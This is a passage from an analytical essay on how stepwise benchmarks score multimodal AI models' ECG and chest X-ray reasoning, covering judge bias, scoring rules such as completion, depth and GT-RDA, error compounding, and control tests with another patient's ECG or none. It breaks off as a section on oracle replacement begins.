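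The generator and the judge both belong to the Qwen family, as do seven of the 11 models that Yang and colleagues tested. Models from one family often share training data and are likely to share some mistakes. Suppose they have all learned the wrong attachment for one of those hip muscles. The generator would write the error into the reference trace, and the judge would not catch it. The judge would then give full marks to a tested Qwen model that repeats the error, and might mark a model from another company wrong for stating the correct attachment.

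How much this happens is unknown. The judge receives the image as well as the reference and is instructed to give the image priority when scoring the visual step, so it can overrule a false description. Google's Gemini-3-Flash also had the lowest error rates of all the models, so favouritism did not decide first place, but it could still affect the order of the rest. Rerunning the filter and the scoring with a judge from another model family would show how much the results depend on the choice of judge. A doctor's review of a few hundred reference traces would show how many contain false steps.

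Oh and colleagues object more generally to references of this kind. They argue that if a language model wrote the reference explanation, a comparison with it mainly measures how well the tested model imitates the writer's style. They were criticizing earlier ECG work in which neither the writer nor the judge had examined the signal. The objection is weaker against Yang and colleagues, whose generator and judge both receive the image, though either could still misread it.

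### Cases the benchmarks leave out

Each method works only for some cases, and the researchers removed or never included the others.

| Benchmark | Left out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Noisy recordings, values close to a limit, patients with several conditions at once | The correct answer would be open to dispute |
| Lee and colleagues | Findings defined by texture, such as hazy patches in the lung, and fluid around the lung | Organ masks do not show them, and radiologists often lack agreed, measurable criteria |
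| Choi and colleagues | Pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) | No reliable segmentation model supplies the outlines |
| Yang and colleagues | Questions whose trace failed the filter, full written reports, real clinical decisions | Traces had to support a known answer, and short questions are easier to control |

If the program reports a PR interval of 205 ms but has overestimated it by 5 ms, the correct answer changes from yes to no. Two careful cardiologists might also disagree about such a recording. Removing these recordings makes the reference answers more reliable, but it also removes the patients for whom careful measurement matters most.

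Questions about measured values make up for part of this loss, because a model that reads every QRS complex 20 ms too long would pick the wrong range even on a clear-cut recording. The benchmark has no substitute for the missing patients with several conditions. Textbook cases rarely test whether a model can tell which finding belongs to which condition, as those patients' recordings do.

Lee and colleagues took the opposite risk. Their quality rules for the heart require sound masks but don't require the ratio to be well clear of 0.50. A heart with a ratio of 0.51 can therefore enter the benchmark as definitely enlarged, although a measurement error of 1% of the chest width would be enough to change the label to normal. A model that disagrees with the reference on such an image is not necessarily wrong.

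Oh and colleagues accept that their selection does not represent ordinary patients, but they say the benchmark tests "necessary minimum competence". They argue that a model that fails on textbook recordings is not ready for harder ones, though passing does not show that it would work in a clinic. This is a fair defence of their conclusions about models that fail, provided the reference answers are right. It helps little in comparing two models that both pass, because they might differ widely on a borderline case such as an interval of 205 ms. Oh and colleagues plan to bring borderline cases back once they can score a model for recognising that a recording is ambiguous.

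## Asking one step at a time: the question loop and its scores

Once each step has a reference answer, the evaluator has to turn the steps into questions, write the wrong options, and decide what happens after a mistake. For the ECG benchmark, Oh and colleagues adapted a protocol that Lee and colleagues had devised for chest X-rays. They question the model in one continuous conversation:

1. The model receives the ECG and gives an initial diagnosis by answering a yes/no question, such as whether the recording suggests complete left bundle branch block. The test continues whether the answer is right or wrong.
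2. For criterion selection, the model picks from a list the criterion to check for this diagnosis.
3. For finding identification, it answers a question such as "Is the QRS duration prolonged on this ECG?"
4. For grounding, it answers one or more of three questions: which leads show the finding, which segment of the ten-second recording contains it, and which range the measured value falls into.
5. For the diagnostic decision, it says whether the findings so far establish the diagnosis, rule it out, or leave it open. If they leave it open, the correct answer is that further findings are required.
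6. If the diagnosis is still open, the evaluator goes back to step 2 for the next finding.

Steps 2 to 5 form the loop, and the number of passes depends on the diagnosis and the recording. A narrow QRS complex rules out complete left bundle branch block straight away, while confirming the diagnosis can take four passes. The grounding questions also depend on the finding. For a notched wave, the model gives the leads and the segment, since there is no duration to report. For a prolonged QRS complex, it gives the segment and the measured range.

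The order of the questions keeps some of them from giving away the answers to others. Asking which leads show notched R waves reveals that the R waves are notched, so that question has to come after the one asking whether they are. The initial diagnosis comes before the loops because they name the relevant criteria, which could give away the diagnosis.

Before the conversation starts, every model receives the same instructions to follow textbook criteria and to say that more findings are needed when the evidence so far is necessary but not sufficient. Without these instructions, a model might answer yes after one convincing finding, as some clinicians would, and lose marks for breaking a rule it hadn't been given. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, compares each reply with the reference answer, so a correct reply in different words still counts.

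### Wrong options that resemble the right one

A multiple-choice question tests a step only if the wrong options are plausible. For criterion selection, some wrong options come from the same clinical category as the right one, such as "normal PR interval" beside "prolonged PR interval". A model that has only learned to associate AV block with the PR interval cannot choose between them. Others are findings that appear in the recording but are irrelevant to the diagnosis, which a model would pick if it named whatever looked abnormal instead of applying the rule.

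For grounding questions, Oh and colleagues also construct the wrong options so that the type of wave alone doesn't reveal the answer. Suppose a question asks for the segment with a notched R wave, and the options are one QRS complex, two T waves and a flat stretch. The R wave is the upward spike of the QRS complex, so a model could answer correctly by finding the only spike, without detecting a notch. The 10 ms ranges for a measured QRS duration serve a similar purpose. Several of them can count as prolonged, so knowing that the complex is prolonged doesn't identify the right one.

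They also ran a version without grounding options, in which the model gives the start and end of the segment itself. The answer counts as correct if its overlap with a valid segment is at least half of the total time the two cover. For example, if the QRS complex runs from 1.20 to 1.32 seconds and the model answers 1.24 to 1.36, the overlap is 0.08 seconds and the combined span is 0.16 seconds. The overlap is exactly half, so the answer counts as correct.

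### What each score isolates

Oh and colleagues calculated four main scores. They also had a program choose answers at random to find what a model with no ability would score on each.

| Score | What it measures | Ability it isolates | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial diagnosis accuracy | Share of correct answers to the opening yes/no question | Diagnosing without help from the later questions | 50% |
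| Completion | Share of cases in which the model answers every question in the loops correctly | Getting through the whole chain | 0.24% |
| Depth | Average number of steps passed per finding, from 0 to 4 | Progress through a single loop | 0.32 |
| GT-RDA | Share of correct final decisions when the model receives the correct answers to all earlier steps | Drawing the conclusion from the evidence | 33% |

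GT-RDA stands for "ground-truth-reasoning-based diagnosis accuracy". It is often compared with initial accuracy to see how much a correct chain of reasoning helps, but the two have different chance levels. The opening question has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%, while the final decision has three, so guessing scores about 33%. A model that falls from 50% to 33% is therefore at chance level on both.

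GT-RDA also scores only the last decision in each chain. By then the findings are enough to confirm or rule out the diagnosis, so the correct answer is always yes or no, never that more findings are needed. A model that answers yes at every decision would still be right in roughly half of the cases, even though it would diagnose left bundle branch block from a wide QRS complex alone. An evaluator has to score the earlier decisions as well to detect this error.

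Completion has a hard version, which allows no mistakes, and a more lenient soft version. The two physicians who took the test scored between one and seven percentage points higher on the soft version. The soft version can't simply allow any one mistake per case, because the random program scores 0.24% on both versions. Random guessing is much more likely to produce exactly one mistake than none, so that rule would have made the program's soft score several times its hard score. Below, "completion" means the hard version.

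### Scoring a case of left bundle branch block

Oh and colleagues explain depth with a hypothetical recording of complete left bundle branch block. The model has to establish four findings, two of them about the lateral leads, which record from the left side of the heart.

| Finding | Criterion | Present? | Grounding | Decision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged QRS complex | Right | Right | Segment right, range wrong | Not asked | 2.5 |
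| Mainly downward QRS complexes in V1 and V2 | Right | Right | Right | Right | 4 |
| Purely upward QRS complexes in the lateral leads | Right | Wrong | Not asked | Not asked | 1 |
| Notched R waves in the lateral leads | Right | Right | Leads wrong | Not asked | 2 |

Each step is worth one point, and grounding divides its point equally among its questions. In the first loop, the model finds the right segment but chooses the wrong range for the duration, so it gets half a point for grounding and the loop ends. The evaluator then inserts the correct answers for that loop into the conversation and starts the next one. In the last loop, the model names the wrong leads and gets nothing for grounding, because the question about the segment never comes up. The depth for this case is

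(2.5 + 4 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 2.375

A perfect run would take 19 questions. This model answers ten correctly and three incorrectly, and never reaches the other six. Its completion for the case is zero because it chose the wrong range at the fourth question. Its GT-RDA does not depend on any of these answers, because the evaluator supplies the whole correct chain up to the last decision and asks only whether the patient has the condition.

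To score the whole benchmark, Oh and colleagues pool the scores of all findings instead of first averaging them within each case, so diagnoses that require many findings count for more. Suppose the only other case had a single finding, on which the model scored 4. The pooled depth would be (2.5 + 4 + 1 + 2 + 4) / 5 = 2.7, while averaging the two cases would give about 3.2. Neither method is wrong, but a model that struggles with bundle branch block will score lower under pooling.

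### How mistakes add up along a chain

Completion is strict because every question gives the model another chance to fail. If the steps are independent, the expected completion is the product of their accuracies:

completion = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

When every step has the same accuracy *p*, this becomes *p*ⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula for long tasks in general, and they turn it around to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level *s*:

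*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A case in the ECG benchmark has about 11 questions on average, 11.07 for one data source and 11.40 for the other. The paper's main text gives the average as about eight, but dividing the benchmark's 72,000 questions by its 6,443 cases also gives about 11. The table compares this average with a short chain of four questions and with the 19-question bundle branch block example.

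| Accuracy per step | 4 questions | 11 questions | 19 questions | Completion falls below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 83% | 69 questions |
| 95% | 81% | 57% | 38% | 14 questions |
| 90% | 66% | 31% | 14% | 7 questions |
| 80% | 41% | 9% | 1% | 4 questions |

A model can therefore complete few cases even if it answers individual questions fairly well. If a case has 11 equally hard and independent steps, a completion rate of 6%, close to the best that any model achieved, corresponds to 77% accuracy per step. The specialist physician who took the test likewise answered at least 92% of every type of question correctly but completed only 71% to 76% of the cases.

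The steps are unlikely to be fully independent. If a tracing is hard to read, a model may misjudge several findings in the same case, so its mistakes bunch together and leave more of the other cases free of error. Take a model that is right 80% of the time at each of 11 steps. If all of its mistakes fall on the same fifth of the recordings, it completes 80% of the cases instead of 9%. If they are spread so that every case has at least one, it completes none. In general, completion lies between these limits:

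1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)] ≤ completion ≤ the lowest *p*

When the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. For 11 steps at 95%, the range is 45% to 95%. The product is a useful estimate of the completion rate, but finding the actual rate requires measuring it.

Accuracy can also fall as the conversation gets longer. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as one new word arrived per turn. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Raising its first-turn accuracy to the fifteenth power would have predicted far fewer runs with errors. An evaluator who tests each diagnostic step in a separate conversation could likewise overestimate how often a model gets every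 step right.

### How far guessing gets a model

Oh and colleagues measured how often a program that guesses at random completes a case, and found 0.24% for one data source and 0.23% for the other. These rates are higher than the average of 11 questions per case would suggest. Random guesses answer 11 yes/no questions correctly about once in 2,000 attempts, or 0.05% of the time, and many of the ECG questions are harder to guess because they have more than two options. The rates are probably higher because chains differ in length, and the short ones supply nearly all the lucky completions. If half of the cases had four yes/no questions and half had 18, the average would still be 11, but random guessing would complete about 3% of the cases.

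The floor for depth follows from the chance of passing each step. A model gets the second point only if it has passed both the first and the second step, and so on:

depth = *p*₁ + *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄

Assume for illustration that there are five criteria to choose from, two answers about the finding, a single grounding question with four options, and three possible decisions. Random answers then give

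0.2 + 0.1 + 0.025 + 0.008 = 0.33

which is close to the measured 0.32.

For a model trained on large amounts of medical text, though, 0.32 is too easy a comparison. Suppose a model knows every criterion from textbooks and guesses everything else. With the same options, its depth is

1 + 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.042 = 1.67

This model reaches a depth of 1.7 without using the recording at all. That score is far above the random floor, but it is not evidence that a model can read an ECG. The corresponding floor for completion remains low. This model would complete a case with one finding about 4% of the time, and each further finding would multiply that rate by another 4%.

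### After a wrong answer

The completion score stops the evaluation at the model's first mistake, while for the depth score the evaluator abandons the current loop, supplies the correct answers and continues with the next finding. An evaluator could also leave the mistake in place and continue the conversation, but each of these three rules hides something about the model.

Lee and colleagues stop their main test of chest X-ray reasoning at the first wrong answer, because they assume that nobody can infer valid reasoning beyond that point. Stopping there prevents a mistake from distorting later questions, but the evaluator learns nothing about the remaining steps. In the bundle branch block example, a model that misjudges one duration by 10 ms gets the same completion score of zero as a model that gets all 19 questions wrong.

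Letting the model continue from its own mistakes is closest to ordinary use, where nobody corrects it halfway. *ASCENT* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosis in successive steps, measures how much such correction changes the results. Each step starts from the model's working diagnosis in the previous step, which the evaluator replaces with the correct one in one version of the test and leaves unchanged in the other. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, for OpenAI's o3-mini, the strongest model in the benchmark.

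| Step | Correct diagnosis supplied | Model's own diagnosis kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

o3-mini seems to improve over the first three steps when it is given the correct diagnosis, but it gets steadily worse when it relies on its own. It made a wrong diagnosis in 275 cases and did not recover later in any of them. A reader who saw only the first column would get a badly misleading idea of how the model performs when it works through a patient's case alone. The model dates from early 2025, and newer ones may be better at detecting their own errors.

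Part of such a drop can come from the test itself, because questions written for a correct conversation may make no sense after a wrong answer. In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested this in conversations about short texts by replacing the correct earlier answers with a model's own, which made 23% of the questions invalid. One question used "it" to ask how a band's first song had fared, but the model had failed to name a song, so the word referred to nothing. The ECG loop would have the same problem. If a model says that the R waves are not notched, asking it which leads show the notched R waves contradicts its answer and reveals the correct one.

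Supplying the correct earlier answers avoids these contradictions. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing, and *TRACER* (2026), which deals with AI agents that choose software tools, uses it to measure one component without the effect of earlier mistakes. The drawback is that it hides how the model copes with those mistakes, which can affect which model looks better. Li and colleagues compared four systems and had people hold 1,446 conversations with them. GraphFlow outscored a simpler system, BERT, 64.9 to 63.2 when both were given correct earlier answers. When they relied on their own earlier answers, BERT led 54.6 to 49.6, and the people who talked to both systems also found BERT's answers correct more often.

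To isolate one effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the conversation and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models, including larger ones, made more new errors when their history contained more errors. Versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. This is compatible with the collapse of o3-mini, which also reasons before answering, because Sinha and colleagues counted an addition as correct if it followed from the previous total, even if that total was wrong. In a diagnosis, a model can reason correctly from a wrong premise and still reach the wrong conclusion.

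A model may also fail to use the correct earlier answers it is given. *OmniAssistBench* (2026) tests models on conversations about videos, and supplying correct earlier answers raised scores only modestly in some cases. The models quickly copied the short style of those answers but failed to connect their content with the video. Copying could also distort GT-RDA. In a bundle branch block case with four findings, the correct history contains three decisions, each of which is that further findings are required. A model that continues the pattern will wrongly give the same answer a fourth time, although it may be able to draw the right conclusion from the four findings in a plain list.

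No single rule is sufficient, so an evaluator can apply two and compare the results. *Omanic* (2026), a test whose questions require several facts in sequence, reports the error rate for each step both in isolation and as part of a chain. The chained results exclude questions that a model can answer without the preceding steps, because an earlier mistake could not have affected those answers.

### Equal depth, different weaknesses

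Under Depth, the model receives the correct answer between loops but not within them, so when it fails one step of a loop, the score doesn't show whether it could have done the later steps. In the third loop of the bundle branch block example, the model wrongly says that the finding is absent and scores 1. It might have named the correct leads and segment if it had been told that the finding was there, but it is never asked to.

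As a result, two models with different weaknesses can have the same depth. In this invented example, each loop has one grounding question and the steps are independent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion selection | 100% | 100% |
| Finding identification | 50% | 75% |
| Grounding | 100% | 50% |
| Diagnostic decision | 100% | 100% |
| Depth | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Model A does no better than chance at detecting whether a finding is present, but it always locates the findings it correctly detects. Model B detects more findings but locates only half of them. Model A's developer should work on detection and Model B's on localisation, but neither could tell this from the depth score.

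An average can also fall at a step where the model rarely stops. An average depth of 2 could mean that every loop ends after the finding identification step, or that half of the loops fail at criterion selection and the other half succeed completely. Oh and colleagues may be right that models usually choose the right criterion and then fail at perception, but the average depths between 1 and 2 that they cite as evidence can't establish this on their own.

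Accuracy by question type can show which step fails. Oh and colleagues report it for three of the models and both physicians, because occasional errors accumulate over a long chain and lower completion. A full breakdown requires asking every question in every case, even after a mistake. In the invented example, it would show Model A's 50% accuracy in finding identification and Model B's 50% in grounding. It would also separate lead, segment and measurement questions, which depth combines into a single point. A model might reliably name the leads that show an abnormality but be unable to measure it.

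## What the staged ECG test found

Oh and colleagues ran 19 models through the question loop on 3,084 cases from PTB-XL and 3,359 from MIMIC-IV-ECG, two large public collections of ECGs. Five of the models specialise in ECGs, five cover medicine more broadly and nine are general-purpose. No model completed more than about 7% of the chains in either collection.

The newest general-purpose models in the test are GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, both from December 2025. Other ECG tests cover newer models, but they don't score every step of a reasoning chain, and two of them score only the final answer. *ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash three sets of multiple-choice ECG questions, and both models scored between 56% and 60% on each set. In *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), seven models, including GPT-5.4, averaged 17 points out of 100 on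 ECG reading, the weakest of 13 cardiology tasks.

The table gives the PTB-XL scores of nine models from the first version of the staged benchmark paper, published in March 2026.

| Model | Type | Date | Initial diagnosis | Completion | Depth | GT-RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE (7B) | ECG | October 2024 | 80.9% | 5.5% | 1.24 | 35.2% |
| GEM (7B) | ECG | March 2025 | 84.4% | 6.1% | 1.34 | 65.7% |
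| ECG-R1-RL (8B) | ECG | February 2026 | 85.4% | 5.9% | 1.79 | 22.7% |
| MedGemma (27B) | Medical | July 2025 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 1.51 | 76.5% |
| Hulu-Med (32B) | Medical | October 2025 | 57.5% | 3.2% | 1.62 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | General | November 2025 | 59.7% | 5.7% | 1.63 | 89.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | General | July 2025 | 55.1% | 3.4% | 2.01 | 86.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | December 2025 | 65.9% | 6.3% | 2.09 | 91.8% |
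| GPT-5.2 | General | December 2025 | 67.8% | 5.8% | 1.97 | 85.7% |

*"B" stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size. Dates are those of the model's release or of the paper describing it.*

The October revision changes some scores slightly. For example, ECG-R1-RL goes from 85.4% and 5.9% to 85.9% and 6.4%. Oh and colleagues ran each model once and reported no error bars, so differences of a point or less between models mean little.

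### Many correct diagnoses, few complete chains

On PTB-XL, ECG-R1-RL gives the correct initial diagnosis in 85.9% of cases (roughly 2,650) but completes only 6.4% of the chains (roughly 200). *ECG-R1* (2026) presents the model as reliable at interpreting ECGs. Its developers trained it on interpretations based on measured features and textbook thresholds, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that cite diagnostic evidence. Evidently a model can learn to write such interpretations without being able to answer questions about the evidence.

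Most models that don't specialise in ECGs were close to guessing on the initial diagnosis, so they had little accuracy for a staged test to explain. When Oh and colleagues read the replies of the smallest ones, which have three or four billion parameters, they found that these models also often lost track of the conversation and gave irrelevant or repetitive answers. A completion rate of 1% is therefore weak evidence of how well such a model reads an ECG.

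On the 73 PTB-XL cases, Physician A, a general practitioner, and Physician B, a specialist in internal medicine, each got 63 initial diagnoses right, and ECG-R1-RL got 62. Their end-point accuracy was therefore nearly the same, but Physician A completed 41 chains and Physician B 52, while ECG-R1-RL completed 6. Across the PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG subsets, the physicians completed between 51% and 76% of the chains.

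Physician A's results also show that a broken chain does not make a diagnosis baseless. On the PTB-XL cases, A made 63 correct diagnoses but completed only 41 chains, and few people would call the difference guesswork. The finding that needs explaining is that a model diagnoses as well as the physicians but completes far fewer chains.

### Where the chains break

Accuracy by question type, measured on the same 73 PTB-XL cases, helps locate the failures. Where the number of options is fixed, it determines the guessing rate.

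| Question | Guessing | ECG-R1-RL | Gemini-3-Flash | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which criterion? | – | 85% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Is the finding present? | 50% | 73% | 61% | 90% | 93% |
| In which leads? | – | 54% | 68% | 98% | 100% |
| In which segment? | 25% | 26% | 53% | 100% | 99% |
| What range of values? | 20% | 30% | 36% | 95% | 100% |
| What follows? | 33% | 36% | 67% | 87% | 92% |

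Gemini-3-Flash selects the right criterion 96% of the time, but it finds the right segment only 53% of the time and the right range of values only 36%. The physicians score at least 95% on both of these grounding questions, so the tracings are legible and the options distinguishable. The range score is less stable than the others, and on the 74 MIMIC-IV-ECG cases it was 55%.

Oh and colleagues conclude that models can select the right criteria but can't connect them to the signal, and that they fail mainly at fine-grained grounding. ECG-R1-RL is a good example, since it can often detect that a finding is present but locates it no better than chance.

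Gemini-3-Flash fits less well, because its trouble starts one step earlier. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest. If *p* is its accuracy and *c* the guessing rate, the share it knows is

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

After correction for guessing, Gemini-3-Flash's score is 22% on questions about whether a finding is present, 38% on questions about the segment and about 20% on questions about the value. ECG-R1-RL's scores are 46%, 1% and 12%. The correction simplifies by treating each answer as either knowledge or luck, but it makes questions with different numbers of options comparable. Gemini-3-Flash seems at least as weak at noticing a finding as at locating it.

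Somewhat newer models still have trouble with measurement. *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the values models reported with values computed from the signal in almost 80,000 recordings. The strongest models without special training, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, were off by an average of about 24 to 26 ms on the PR interval and 14 to 21 ms on the QRS complex. Most of the staged test's ranges for a prolonged QRS complex are only 10 ms wide, so errors of that size would often lead to the wrong option. Training can reduce these errors. Gao and colleagues trained a model of only two billion parameters on tracings with colour-coded waves, and it was off by an average of 9 ms on the PR interval and 4.5 ms on the QRS complex.

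### When the model receives the correct history

Most models do much better on the final decision when the evaluator supplies the correct answers to every earlier step (GT-RDA). On PTB-XL, Hulu-Med (32B) rises from 57% on the initial diagnosis to 99%, and Gemini-3-Flash from 64% to 92%. These models could draw the right conclusion from written evidence that they couldn't extract from the recording themselves.

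ECG-R1-RL instead drops from 86% to 23%. Oh and colleagues take the drop as a sign that ECG-specific models link a recording's overall look directly to a diagnosis and have not learned to reason from findings. But that does not fully explain a score as low as 23%. A model that ignored the history and repeated its initial diagnosis would score 86%, and one that chose at random among the three options would score 33%. To score below 33%, a model has to favour a wrong option, most likely "further findings are required", which is never correct at the last decision.

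The October revision includes an experiment that removes this option:

1. For a case with *K* findings, the evaluator supplies the correct answers for the first finding and asks for the diagnosis, with only "yes" and "no" as options.
2. The evaluator repeats the question with the first two findings, then the first three, until the history covers all *K*.
3. Oh and colleagues group the answers by the share of findings supplied: up to a quarter, up to a half, up to three quarters, and more than that.

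In the last group, which includes every case with its full set of findings, ECG-R1-RL scores about 90%. If its yes-or-no answers in the standard test are also right about 90% of the time, its score of 23% there means that it gives such an answer in only about a quarter of the cases (0.23 / 0.9 ≈ 0.26) and requests further findings in the rest. On this estimate, most of the apparent collapse comes from the choice of answer format.

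ECG-R1-RL still replied that further findings were required when that was no longer an option. With between half and three quarters of the findings supplied, it did so in 12% of the PTB-XL questions and 18% of the MIMIC-IV-ECG questions. It may be copying that reply from the supplied history. Oh and colleagues warn that only a controlled comparison of prompts could show that the wording or the options account for the whole gap.

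The 90% score doesn't show that ECG-R1-RL reasons from the findings either. Its initial diagnosis was already right 86% of the time, so it could have scored nearly as well by repeating that diagnosis. An evaluator could test this by keeping the yes/no format and the correct history but swapping in another patient's ECG. A model that relies on the history would stay near 90%, while one that relies on its impression of the recording would drop to about 50%.

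A similar test exists for GEM, another ECG specialist, but with all three options available. With the correct history and the right ECG, GEM makes the right final decision in 67% of the PTB-XL cases. With the same history but another patient's ECG, or no ECG at all, it is right in 31%, which is no better than chance. This supports the idea of a global impression better than the ECG-R1-RL result does, because the answer format stays the same in all three conditions.

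One finding also did little to help models without ECG training. In PTB-XL cases with at least four findings, Gemini-3-Flash scored 58.0% both on the initial diagnosis and after receiving the first finding. Hulu-Med (32B) went from 53.6% to 54.1%. A single finding often leaves several diagnoses open, so this result doesn't indicate a fault in the models. The groups also contain different cases, because only a case with four or more findings can have a quarter or less of them supplied. Accuracy across the groups therefore doesn't track one fixed set of patients.

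### Why a physician scored below Gemini-3-Flash

On the 73 PTB-XL cases, Gemini-3-Flash got 94.5% of the final decisions right when it had the correct history. Physician B got 89.0% right and Physician A got 72.6%. The ranking was the same on the MIMIC-IV-ECG cases, but Physician A got 89.2% right.

Physician A made the initial diagnosis correctly in 86% of the PTB-XL cases, against 67% for Gemini-3-Flash, so it would be odd to conclude that Gemini-3-Flash is the better diagnostician. The final decision is a narrower test, in which the model has to match findings that are already written down against a textbook rule. Gemini-3-Flash doesn't need the recording for this. Across all of PTB-XL, it scores 92.0% with the right ECG, 91.6% with another patient's and 93.3% with none.

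A physician who receives the same list can also look at the tracing and may disagree with what the list says about it. Or the physician may want more evidence than the benchmark's logic diagram requires. The percentages can't tell these apart, but they do contain a clue. Over all decisions in the PTB-XL subset, including those made before the evidence is complete, Physician A scored 87% and Gemini-3-Flash 67%. Assume an average of two and a half decisions per case, and the same supplied history for both scores. Physician A then got about 96% of the earlier decisions right:

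(2.5 × 86.8 − 72.6) / 1.5 = 96

The same calculation gives 49% for Gemini-3-Flash. The correct answer to the earlier decisions is that further findings are required, so Gemini-3-Flash seems to decide too early about half the time. Physician A rarely did, and may have been too cautious at the final decision. Readiness to decide raises the GT-RDA score, but the earlier decisions matter at least as much in a clinic, because a doctor who settles on a diagnosis after one finding stops looking for the others.

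### Taking away the right ECG

Oh and colleagues also repeated the test with GEM, ECG-R1-RL and Gemini-3-Flash under two control conditions. In one, the model received no ECG, and in the other it received an ECG from an unrelated case with a different diagnosis. The questions and reference answers stayed the same. The table shows the PTB-XL results.

| Model | Score | Right ECG | Another patient's ECG | No ECG |
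|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Initial diagnosis | 84.4% | 54.9% | 55.4% |
| | Completion | 6.1% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| | Depth | 1.34 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| ECG-R1-RL | Initial diagnosis | 85.9% | 54.2% | 50.1% |
| | Completion | 6.4% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| | Depth | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Initial diagnosis | 63.7% | 55.5% | 55.1% |
| | Completion | 6.8% | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| | Depth | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.88 |

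*Depths with the right ECG, and GEM's completion with the right ECG, are from the March version.*

The initial diagnoses of the two ECG specialists clearly depend on the recording. Without it, their accuracy falls from about 85% to between 50% and 55%, and even that need not reflect any insight. GEM's scores without an ECG exactly match the share of cases where "no" is the correct answer, which is 55.35% on PTB-XL (1,707 of 3,084 cases) and 50.73% on MIMIC-IV-ECG. GEM therefore very probably answered "no" every time.

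Depth changes much less. Across the three models, both controls and both collections, it stays at 72% to 91% of its value with the right ECG. Oh and colleagues infer that the models use the recording for a general impression, and that it helps them little with questions about specific waves and values.

The percentages understate the effect of the recording, because criterion selection doesn't require an image. A reader who knows every criterion and guesses the rest would reach a depth of about 1.7. Physician B reached 3.73 on the PTB-XL subset, so even this physician might keep about 45% of the score without an ECG.

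Subtracting the first step gives a fairer comparison. GEM chooses the right criterion about 60% of the time and Gemini-3-Flash about 96%. If those rates stay the same without an ECG, depth beyond the first step falls from 0.74 to 0.43 for GEM (58% retained) and from 1.13 to 0.92 for Gemini-3-Flash (81% retained). Oh and colleagues' interpretation is still supported for Gemini-3-Flash, since the right recording adds only about a fifth of a step. For GEM, the recording matters a good deal more than is apparent from the raw figures. Accuracy by question type under the same controls would show whether the recording helps with noticing findings or with locating them.

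### What a completed chain is worth

Gemini-3-Flash can complete chains without the right ECG, even though completion should be the safest score because a model can hardly answer 11 questions correctly by luck. It completes about 210 of the PTB-XL chains (6.8%) with the right ECG and about 165 (5.4%) with another patient's. At least 45 of the 210 must have depended on the right recording, but up to 165 may have succeeded without it, depending on how far the two sets of completed chains overlap.

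The same subtraction gives better results for the ECG-specialist models. At least 92 of ECG-R1-RL's 198 completed chains and at least 133 of GEM's 189 depended on having the right recording. Although the three models have nearly the same completion rate, a completed chain from GEM is much better evidence that the model read the recording than one from Gemini-3-Flash.

How can a model complete a chain about a recording it has never seen? Many of the completed chains may ask for little that is specific to the patient. If the original recording lacks a finding such as raised ST segments, most other recordings will lack it too, and a finding that isn't there has no location to point to. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy by question type also makes long completed chains unlikely. If its errors are independent, it passes a single loop with one segment question and one measurement question about 8% of the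 time:

0.96 × 0.61 × 0.53 × 0.36 × 0.67 = 0.075

Two such loops in a row would succeed about 0.6% of the time. The model completes nearly 7% of all chains, so most of its successes probably come from short chains or chains with few grounding questions. Completion also does not rise with depth across models. PULSE, with a depth of 1.24, completes 5.5% of the PTB-XL chains, while Gemini-2.5-Pro, with a depth of 2.01, completes 3.4%. Several very different models complete between 5% and 7% of chains, which is consistent with all of them succeeding on the same easy cases.

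The results of the version without grounding options are consistent with this. Removing the options should have made lucky grounding answers rarer, but completion on PTB-XL fell only from 6.8% to 6.3% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 6.4% to 5.8% for ECG-R1-RL. Oh and colleagues conclude that the multiple-choice format doesn't cause the grounding failures, which seems right. The small drop also suggests that the models didn't guess many of the grounding answers in the chains they completed.

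Gemini-3-Flash also gains more from having any ECG than from having the patient's own. Another patient's recording raises its completion from 2.5% to 5.4%, and the right recording adds only 1.4 points more. *ECG Mirage* (Liang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models asked to predict which emergency patients would need intensive care. Google's MedGemma-1.5 did better with an ECG than without one, but no better with the patient's own ECG than with someone else's. Liang and colleagues call this "ECG confusion". Their models also had each patient's written record, which could supply much of the answer, while the staged test provides only the recording and the conversation.

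An evaluator could count only the chains that depend on the patient's ECG by rerunning each completed chain with several other patients' ECGs and discarding any that the model still completes. Sorting the remaining chains by length and number of grounding questions would then show whether any model can follow a long chain by reading the ECG.

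## Correcting one step to find the bottleneck

Scoring each step shows how often a model gets it wrong, but not how many wrong diagnoses those errors cause. A model might misdescribe a rib on a chest X-ray and still judge the heart correctly. To measure what an error costs, an evaluator can correct it and let the model carry on. This is oracle replacement:

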